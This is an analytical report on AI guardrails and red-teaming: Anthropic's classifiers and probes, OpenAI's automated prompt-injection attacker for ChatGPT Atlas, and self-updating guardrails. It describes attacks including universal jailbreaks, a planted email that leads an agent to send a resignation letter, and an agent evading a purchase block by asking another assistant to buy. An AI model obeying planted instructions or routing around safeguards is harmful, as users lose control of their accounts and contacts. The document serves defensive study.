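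On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks, slightly more than a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did. The probe's errors were less similar to the classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors were to each other, so averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either alone. These tests replayed old attacks and cut each exchange to 20,000 tokens, so they don't cover the very long prompts on which several of the probes tested by Kramár and colleagues failed.

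In the final system, when the probe passes an exchange to the Haiku classifier, the decision depends on both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For a month starting in December 2025, the researchers ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe.

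### Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts

Human attackers tested all four designs through bounties. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They divide the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries because some designs received many more attempts than others.

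| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Final system with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| Discovery time | 27 hours (mean of four universal jailbreaks) | 100 hours (one universal jailbreak) | 33 hours (mean of all high-risk) | 30 hours (the only one) |
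| Compute, relative to first column | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in extra compute, which *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at about 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The paper also describes the system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. However, those two rates were measured differently, and most of the drop had already happened in the newer build of the first design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

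The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final system were just as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, and vulnerabilities occurred independently, 198,000 queries would produce at most one vulnerability nearly half the time. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate. This is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helped, but it can't separate the effects of the later changes.

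The guarded model and the bounty both changed over this period. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped attackers, so the newer systems may be better than their scores suggest. But Anthropic also stopped charging queries to participants' credits and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Free queries encourage more attempts, which lowers the rate per query, and smaller rewards may have discouraged people from reporting an attack that answered six of the eight questions. The overall direction of the bias is unclear. The discovery times don't resolve this, because they are self-reported and cover different kinds of vulnerability.

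### Universal jailbreaks from outside the bounty

In the bounty for the two-stage cascade, no single attack got the model to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore understates what more capable attackers can do.

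In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The paper reports an automated method that found a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard in its bounty. UK AISI doesn't state which version of the classifiers it attacked, so the result can't be placed in a column of the table.

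Counting vulnerabilities per query can be misleading. One universal jailbreak in 660,000 queries is about 0.0015 per thousand, which would be the best score in the table, yet the attack cost only about $330. Queries are a reasonable measure of effort when people write them, but an automated attacker can send hundreds of thousands at a twentieth of a cent each. The money and skill an attack requires are more informative measures.

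The attack required considerable skill. It took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with UK AISI's help. It also triggers a classifier often, which should make the attacker easy to notice. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, since improving a classifier that examines one interaction at a time may not be enough. Anthropic has since added measures against this particular attack.

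In a safety roadmap entry dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic compares its new automated attacker with human submissions to bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. Anthropic hasn't yet published the details, but if the result holds up, the vulnerability rates from earlier bounties understate what a well-equipped attacker could find. An automated attacker also makes retesting after each update much more practical. The hours and costs from such tests could later help estimate misuse risk.

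Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment.

### A classifier updated in June 2026

An incident with a later model shows that updating a guardrail quickly can have drawbacks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its safeguards included classifiers that block hacking requests. Mythos 5, released to a few trusted organisations, uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

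According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to this technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, judged both versions extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, though Anthropic doesn't state how many more. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a wider margin between the requests they allowed and dangerous ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the first days after release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model. The 0.05%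 measured with Sonnet 4.5 can't be used as an estimate for Fable 5 because Fable 5 has different classifiers and thresholds.

The bypass may not have justified such a strong reaction. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. A simple count of vulnerabilities measures only the number of questions answered.

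### What happens when the model changes

Cunningham and colleagues think a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifier. The main support for this view is an experiment in which Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of prompts from the first bounty on several configurations.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with harmlessness training | about 14% |
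| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate is low even for the first model because participants often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers. Harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, stopped about an eighth of the attacks that worked without it. The classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. Similarly, UK AISI's testers used a basic jailbreak written by a person to overcome the main model's refusals, and found such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

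This is good evidence that the classifiers provided most of the protection in these systems, but weaker evidence that the model's training hardly matters. Harmlessness training is a broad category, and a model trained on the strongest available attacks might do much better. The experiment also didn't test the two classifiers around a model without safety training, so it doesn't show how many attacks the training stops after they get past the classifiers. The training matters more for the users Anthropic allows to work without the real-time classifiers.

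The claim was made when both classifiers read only text. The final system also depends on a probe fitted to one model's activations. If retraining that model made the old probe score attacks lower, some attacks would never reach the Haiku classifier, because the probe alone decides what to pass on. For attacks that did reach it, the probe would still supply slightly more than half of the final score.

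Cunningham and colleagues fitted one probe to Claude Sonnet 4 for their experiments and used the activations of Sonnet 4.5 for the deployed system, but they didn't test an old probe on a retrained model. Fitting the first probe took only about a quarter of their training data, and they recommend computing the activations afresh during training, which lets a team try several probes at once. Checking a new probe takes much more work than fitting it if the team has to repeat the 1,700 hours of red-teaming that the final system received. An automated attacker could shorten the red-teaming.

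There is also some disagreement about how well probes withstand attack. Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's answers more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues earlier warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model being attacked. The final system's low vulnerability rate is encouraging, but participants attacked the probe and the Haiku classifier together, so the rate doesn't show how well the probe would hold up alone.

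Cunningham, Peng and colleagues preferred not to build the whole defence into the model through training, because this could harm its other abilities, complicate an already complex training process and make weaknesses harder to patch. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless suggest training future models to resist requests to disguise their answers, so that this training and the classifiers would reinforce each other.

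Anthropic has since added a check that depends even more on the model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Claude assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after it responds. With Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper reports that the assessments improve as the models do, and that since June the assessments have exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But an attack that persuades Claude to answer could also persuade it that the conversation was harmless, and any retraining changes both its answers and its assessments.

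## ChatGPT Atlas: an automated attacker that feeds both defences

OpenAI uses an automated attacker to find attacks, then uses those attacks to build the next version of both its model and its guardrails. It described this method in December 2025 for Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in that it had introduced two months earlier (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). In agent mode, the model views web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser, often on sites where the user is logged in. Anyone who can email the user or comment on a page the model visits can place text where the model may read it.

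According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, several security researchers manipulated ChatGPT Atlas shortly after its launch by hiding a few words in a Google Doc or a clipboard link.

### How the loop works

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. The training rewards injections that make the browser agent carry out a harmful task, such as sending an email or a bank transfer. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because such a task can take tens or hundreds of steps, and its outcome is clear only at the end.

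Before settling on an injection, the attacker sends a candidate to a simulator. The simulator runs the agent as if it had come across the text, and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The reasoning may show, for example, that the agent noticed the instruction but dismissed it as irrelevant to the user's request. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again, usually several times.

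OpenAI later tested this kind of feedback while developing GPT-Red, a more powerful automated attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker succeeded more often when it refined its attempts one after another than when it made the same number of independent attempts. In another experiment, they trained small models against different attackers. The models became most robust when the attacker was learning at the same time, and less robust when its weights stayed fixed.

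When the Atlas attacker finds a new class of injection that works, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed, and produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights). OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards around the model. If OpenAI sees real attackers using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process. The December update included a new checkpoint and stronger safeguards.

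The attacker serves as the inner maximisation in adversarial training. Its weights retain what it learned from earlier searches, so it doesn't start each new search from scratch. OpenAI can also build a better attacker whenever it has a better language model to start from.

### One malicious email, two kinds of repair

In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, treats its instruction as genuine and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

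OpenAI used this attack to strengthen Atlas but doesn't list the resulting changes. The record of the attack could support repairs to both defences. For training, OpenAI could place the email in a simulated inbox, repeat the user's request and reward the agent for ignoring the email and finishing the reply. A simplified version of the rewards used with GPT-Red is

$$r_{\text{attacker}}=V\,S,\qquad r_{\text{agent}}=(1-S)\,T$$

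where V is 1 if the attack kept to the rules of the exercise, S is 1 if the harmful action took place, and T is 1 if the agent completed the user's task. An agent that sends no resignation but also writes no reply has S = 0 and T = 0, so it earns nothing. This discourages it from becoming safe by giving up.

The same record shows where the agent's actions stopped matching the request. A monitor could compare the request for an out-of-office reply with the proposed letter to the chief executive, and stop the agent before it sent anything. OpenAI could also add an instruction stating that text in an email doesn't come from the user, or have the browser ask for confirmation. Atlas was already designed to ask before certain consequential actions, including sending an email, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the user in the example would have been asked.

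These repairs cover different cases. If the user had asked the agent to email the chief executive about something else, a monitor might not flag the recipient, but a well-trained model could still ignore the injected instruction. A confirmation request works no matter how persuasive the injection is, as long as the user reads it.

If OpenAI releases both repairs together and the resignation email attack then fails, the team can't tell which one stopped it. An engineer might later remove a safeguard that seemed redundant and find that the model had depended on it. To avoid this, the team would have to test all four combinations of old and new models with old and new safeguards, much as Google did with Gemini and a warning in the prompt.

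### Where an inside attacker has the advantage

OpenAI's automated attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which outside users can't see. OpenAI also understands the defences in detail and has far more computing power than most attackers, so it can hope to find an injection and fix the weakness before anyone else exploits it. OpenAI reports that the automated attacker found strategies absent from both its human red-teaming and outside reports.

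That lead may be short. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that imitated the notes a model makes while reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's conclusions as its own. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers had never seen this type of attack. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that researchers outside the company discovered it at around the same time.

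When Wallace and colleagues trained an automated attacker against a single model, it often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. An agent trained on those attacks might learn to resist little else. They therefore trained GPT-Red against many models with different strengths. In an early run against nine models, attacks developed for one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to target each model's particular weaknesses.

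Even so, GPT-Red's developers limit its search by letting it alter only one tool response, such as a single web page, or a small set of files. This stops it from succeeding by changing things a real attacker couldn't reach, but a real attacker may control several pages. GPT-Red has also had less training with images and long conversations, although Atlas's agent navigates by looking at screenshots. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red is "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered". This helps it find variants of that attack, but Wallace and colleagues accept that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

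### Missing measurements, and some later ones

OpenAI's account of the December update gives no attack success rates, so it isn't clear whether the new checkpoint stopped nearly all of the new attacks or only some. It also doesn't give the time between discovering an attack and releasing a fix, which determines how long users remain exposed.

OpenAI also does not report whether the new checkpoint still resists older attacks or how it affects ordinary tasks, including whether the agent now ignores emailed instructions that the user wants it to follow. OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions instead of asking the agent to take whatever action their emails need, which makes attacks harder but also means using the agent for less.

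OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) fills some of these gaps for later models. It reports that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios taken from a public contest, compared with 13% for people. Not all of this lead came from the attacker's special training. GPT-5.5, without that training, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could test and revise its attempts.

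OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Attacks that imitate a model's reasoning succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and about 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. In a harder test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on kinds of task left out of its training. Across these tests, the model resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks.

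When GPT-Red ran new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a rate of about 3.8% for what OpenAI calls stronger injections. If attempts were independent, 18 would give an even chance of at least one success. OpenAI reports a rate of 0.05% for direct injections, which arrive in the user's own messages, but a browser agent is more exposed to indirect ones.

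GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of these tests, so the low rates may partly reflect that GPT-5.6 learned to resist this particular attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people wrote for the contest, but those attacks date from 2025, before the model existed, so this was a static evaluation. GPT-5.6 also differs from its predecessors in ways other than its adversarial training.

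Wallace and colleagues ran the contest scenarios without the product's outside safeguards, which they say makes the success rates higher than real attackers would achieve. Leaving out those safeguards also means the results can't show how much the guardrail repairs contribute. OpenAI reports that the training left ordinary capabilities unaffected, including in tests for unnecessary refusals, but this finding is about GPT-5.6, not the Atlas update. The results also don't carry over to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection separately.

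### Why OpenAI expects some injections to succeed

OpenAI compares prompt injection with online scams and writes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports that, in the same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that such attacks may never be fully mitigated and advised organisations to reduce the risk and limit the impact. Both are judgements based on how the technology behaves, not formal proofs. They support NIST's practical advice to keep looking for attacks and prepare for some to work.

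Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, doubted that OpenAI's loop would be enough. He told Nolan that automated red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't settle what an agent may do or whose instructions it should follow. The GPT-Red results suggest that automated red-teaming can catch more than that. His point about permissions is stronger, and OpenAI's later work moves in that direction.

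OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster persuades an employee to do something harmful. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time with a particular user request. Filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

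OpenAI therefore limits what an agent can do after an attacker has deceived it. A check called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applied this check to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas. Safe Url probably wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter, though, because the letter did harm without leaking information. That case needs a check on sending email.

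### Outside attacks and the end of Atlas

In January 2026, a month after the update, the security firm Zenity reported new attacks on Atlas to OpenAI, and it presented them publicly in August. SecurityWeek described one in which a comment on the social network X sent the agent to a page with further malicious instructions. The agent then opened WhatsApp, read the user's contact list and sent phishing messages to everyone on it. GPT-Red's one-response limit would have ruled out this attack, which used planted text in two different places.

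Another attack got around a guardrail on actions. Atlas's agent wasn't allowed to click Amazon's final purchase button, so it asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Training the model to ignore the injection would have helped, as would a rule that covered every way of buying. SecurityWeek reports that there is no easy patch, because the attacks use the agent's basic ability to read web pages and act on different sites.

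Zenity's researchers found that Atlas had the most protections of the AI browsing tools they tested, according to The Indian Express's *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* instead rated Google's Chrome with Gemini best, and reported that only Google had fixed every flaw Zenity reported to it. Neither article gives success rates that would settle the comparison. Mascellino's (2026) *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* reports that in June another firm, LayerX, had also tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas, into bypassing their guardrails.

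OpenAI told reporters that it had released an update to protect against Zenity's attacks earlier in the year, and that the protections also cover the browser features of its new ChatGPT app. Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, four days after Zenity's presentation. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* describes a more capable replacement, with multiple tabs, downloads and support for logging in to accounts. The attacks collected for Atlas are a useful starting point for testing the new app, but OpenAI also has to search for attacks that use the added features.

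## AdaptiveGuard: a guardrail retrained on each new attack

OpenAI can retrain both the agent in its browser and the checks around it, but firms that build on another company's model can usually update only the guardrail. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) describes a small guardrail that flags prompts unlike its training data and retrains on them. Two of the researchers work for Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model.

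In tests, AdaptiveGuard learned most new attacks from a handful of examples. But the paper doesn't report how many harmless prompts the guardrail blocked afterwards. Every unfamiliar prompt it learned from was an attack, while a guardrail in a real product would also receive unfamiliar prompts that are harmless.

### Guardrails on prompts they haven't seen

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) shows why guardrails need updates. It tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

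A gap like Qwen3Guard's could arise if the guardrail's training data included the public test prompts and their labels, which is possible because developers train guardrails on large collections of text. The guardrail could then memorise those prompts, which wouldn't help it with any others. It could also have learned the style of well-known jailbreaks without seeing the exact test prompts. Testing it on new prompts in the old style would help separate these explanations, because a guardrail that had only memorised prompts would do badly on those too.

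The new prompts may also be harder, and Young accepts that the test can't prove leakage. Young wrote the prompts to resemble business requests and research questions. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the supplier database, which could be an innocent question.

The two groups also contain different shares of harmless prompts. They make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones, which exaggerates the gap for a guardrail that allows nearly everything. The published totals imply that Google's ShieldGemma-9B detected about a third of the harmful public prompts and that this rate fell by at most nine points on the new ones, though its overall score fell by 27.8. Qwen3Guard's detection of harmful prompts fell much further, from about 90% of the public ones to at most 36% of the new ones. Granite's overall score fell only slightly,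 but it handled only about half the harmful prompts correctly in each group.

A cleaner test uses the same harmful requests before and after disguising them. Yang and colleagues found that Meta's Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plain requests. It caught 50% when a template surrounded them, 20% when program code did, and 12% when they were in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. In a similar comparison, *DecipherGuard* (2025) found that the two best existing guardrails caught 82% and 77% of plain unsafe prompts, and that jailbreak techniques reduced those rates by 24% and 37%.

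### How AdaptiveGuard detects an unfamiliar prompt

AdaptiveGuard is built on GPT-2, an old language model with 137 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 short prompts with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". For each new prompt x, the model computes a list of numbers, f(x), by averaging its internal representations of the tokens. The detector then measures how far f(x) lies from the average of each training class c:

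$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

μ_c is the average for the class, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in features that vary little. Suppose f(x) has two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a prompt differs from the average by 5 in each. The distance is √(5² + 0.5²), or about 5.02, and nearly all of it comes from the first feature.

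The detector measures a prompt's distance from "safe" and from "unsafe", and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was one that 99% of the training prompts fell below. To make unfamiliar prompts stand out more, the researchers also used 17,176 known jailbreaks in training, without teaching the model to classify them as unsafe. Training on these jailbreaks may have made the test attacks easier to detect than a truly new kind of attack would be.

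The researchers tested the detector on ordinary prompts and 1,050 harmful requests disguised with ten kinds of jailbreak. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The second figure is high partly because the test contained more jailbreaks than ordinary prompts. Together, the two figures imply that the detector also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. In a product with 10 million harmless prompts and 1,000 attacks, the same rates would produce about 350,000 false alarms and 955 correct ones, so only about one flagged prompt in 370 would be an attack.

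### Ten attacks in sequence

Once the detector flags a prompt, AdaptiveGuard updates itself with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights W of a layer alone and learns a small correction:

$$W'=W+BA$$

B and A are narrow matrices; here, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. If W had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full retraining could change a million numbers, while LoRA would learn 64,000. One AdaptiveGuard update took 0.6 seconds and 1.3 GB of memory, compared with 2 seconds and 27 GB for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard.

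For each kind of attack, Yang and colleagues set aside 50 prompts for testing and used the rest, about 50, for updates. The guardrail classified and then trained on one prompt at a time. In the main experiment, they reset the guardrail before each new attack. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. Base64 and translation into Zulu took much longer, and the slowest attack needed 38 updates.

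A real guardrail wouldn't start afresh for each attack, so the researchers also trained a single copy on all ten in sequence. When they used every available example, it caught 100% of the test prompts for all ten attacks. When they stopped training on each attack once the guardrail caught 95% of its prompts, it still caught 100% for eight attacks but only 86% for Base64 and 92% for Zulu. Training on those two presumably ran out of examples before reaching 95%. A team that moves on as soon as its guardrail catches most of an attack's prompts may therefore be less prepared for harder attacks that follow.

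Yang and colleagues conclude that the guardrail also remembers earlier attacks. However, their description suggests that they measured each rate just after training on that attack. If so, they showed that the guardrail could still learn a tenth attack, but didn't test whether it could still stop the first by then. Retesting all ten attacks at the end would show whether it had forgotten any.

### Forgetting and false refusals

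Catastrophic forgetting is possible because new training changes weights the model also uses for its old decisions. If the new examples are all Base64 attacks, the loss doesn't penalise changes that make the guardrail worse at judging ordinary English. LoRA limits how much each update can change, but forgetting can still happen.

To measure forgetting, the researchers ran 954 ordinary prompts, 314 safe and 640 unsafe, after every update. They report the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error:

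$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of unsafe prompts the guardrail caught, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of safe prompts it blocked. AdaptiveGuard's score stayed within 0.4 points throughout and ended at a median of 85%, while the larger Llama Guard ended at 80%.

An F1 score of 85% is only 4.7 points higher than a guardrail would get by blocking every prompt. Because two-thirds of these prompts are unsafe, that guardrail would score 80.3% (TP = 640, FP = 314, FN = 0). A score of 85% could mean that the guardrail caught 80% of the unsafe prompts and blocked 17% of the safe ones, or that it caught 90% and blocked 44%. Yang and colleagues don't report a separate false refusal rate, so we can't tell what share of the safe prompts it blocked.

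The researchers also tried full retraining, which updates every weight. The fully retrained guardrail caught 100% of every attack, but whichever attack it had learned, it scored between 80.0% and 80.1% on the ordinary prompts, almost exactly what it would score by blocking nearly everything. LoRA did better on those prompts, but it trained on the same examples, all of which were attacks. The researchers didn't test harmless requests in Base64 or Zulu, so the guardrail could have reached 100% by learning to block anything in those forms.

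The F1 scores also come from the runs in which the guardrail started afresh for each attack. They show that learning one attack did little damage, but they don't measure the damage from learning ten in a row, which could add up.

### Learning from one example of each attack

The idea of quickly retraining a guardrail on observed attacks predates AdaptiveGuard. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Rapid Response* because attackers had broken even strong defences within hours of their release. They argued that if no defence lasts, a developer could watch for new jailbreaks and block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples.

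The researchers tested six jailbreak strategies on three target models, each behind an input filter. For each strategy, a language model used one successful attack to generate up to 1,000 variants with different harmful goals. The researchers then trained the filter on these variants and harmless prompts from real conversations. This reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind, and more than 15-fold on altered versions, such as those using a different cipher.

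Most of the improvement came from the variants. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the researchers trained the filter only on copies of the observed attacks, and about 1.3% of the time when they used all the variants. Another method, text-matching rules written by a language model, worked well against attacks close to the observed ones but noticeably worse against the altered versions.

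Peng and colleagues adjusted the filter's threshold to keep refusals of harmless conversations near their original level, and these refusals rose only slightly. This may be partly because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same source. The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker was responding to the updated filter. They warn that people who know how the updates work might design attacks to exploit them. They also think this approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges better than misuse that needs only one answer.

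Later projects have automated more of the process, as Anthropic did by generating training examples from written rules. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guardrail against an automated attacker that keeps developing new strategies, and reports that the guardrail catches an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks. That average doesn't count harmless prompts, so a guardrail that blocked more prompts of every kind would score higher.

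### A self-updating guardrail in a real product

The best evidence from a working product comes from the security company Sangfor. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the company has updated its guardrail since April 2026 and test AdaptiveGuard on six new threats from customer traffic. Three were jailbreaks that disguised familiar requests, and the other three were kinds of harmful content that the original guardrail hadn't learned to block. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

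| New threat | Sangfor's original guardrail | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor's guardrail after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 92.5 | 97.0 |
| Advice on gambling | 52.4 | 86.4 | 98.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 18.8 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.1 | 99.2 |

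AdaptiveGuard did well on the jailbreaks but failed on both the dangerous misinformation and the false claims about territory. Its automatic updates train the guardrail only on attacks that its detector flags, and the detector missed both kinds because they read like ordinary statements.

Sangfor finds gaps in other ways. Its security staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums, while customers report most of the new kinds of harmful content. A program also groups conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. It sends a group to the staff only once it contains at least 30 conversations, so they don't have to check every odd prompt.

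Once the staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a jailbreak, they apply its disguise to both harmful and harmless requests. For gambling, the harmless half includes advice against betting. The guardrail therefore can't succeed by blocking every prompt in a given style or on a given topic. An earlier version of the guardrail blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts before its role-play update. After the update, it blocked 1.7% of them and caught 97.7% of the harmful ones. So retraining can reduce false refusals if the training data include harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.

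To prevent forgetting, Sangfor retrains the base model each round on the examples kept from every earlier round, instead of further adjusting the same guardrail. The F1 score for classical Chinese was 96.7% after the round that introduced it and 96.2% five rounds later. This works as long as the company can store the old examples and afford to train on all of them. The base model has only 1.7 billion parameters, and a training run took about six hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

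A new version goes into use only if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and no more than 5 points lower than the previous version's on any old one. The second rule allows small losses to add up. If the F1 score on an old threat fell by 4 points in each of five rounds, every version would pass and the total loss would be 20 points. Comparing each version with the best earlier one would prevent this.

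A full round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas updating by hand took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, and the models that write the examples also handled that language poorly. These are the company's own results, and the published tests cover only single exchanges. Ming and colleagues also tested the guardrail on three published jailbreak methods it hadn't trained on, and it scored between 92% and 97%. They don't report a test in which an attacker could adapt to the updated version.

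### Wrong labels and poisoned updates

An unfamiliar prompt may be an attack, a harmless question in a rare language or an ordinary customer using a new feature. Someone has to decide which it is before the guardrail trains on it. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by updating only on known attacks. If AdaptiveGuard treated every flagged prompt as unsafe, the 350,000 false alarms in the earlier example would all become training data, and the guardrail would learn to block more and more harmless prompts.

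A language model could assign the labels, but the guardrail would then tend to learn that model's mistakes. An attack too subtle for the labelling model to detect would enter the training data labelled as harmless, and the update could make the guardrail worse at detecting similar attacks.

Attackers could exploit automatic updates through data poisoning, which means sending prompts designed to teach the guardrail something false. Someone who wanted to disrupt a service might send thousands of harmless questions in an unusual format until the guardrail learned to block that format for everyone. Someone preparing an attack might try to get prompts like the ones they plan to use into the training data with the label "safe". None of the experiments described here measured how well either method works.

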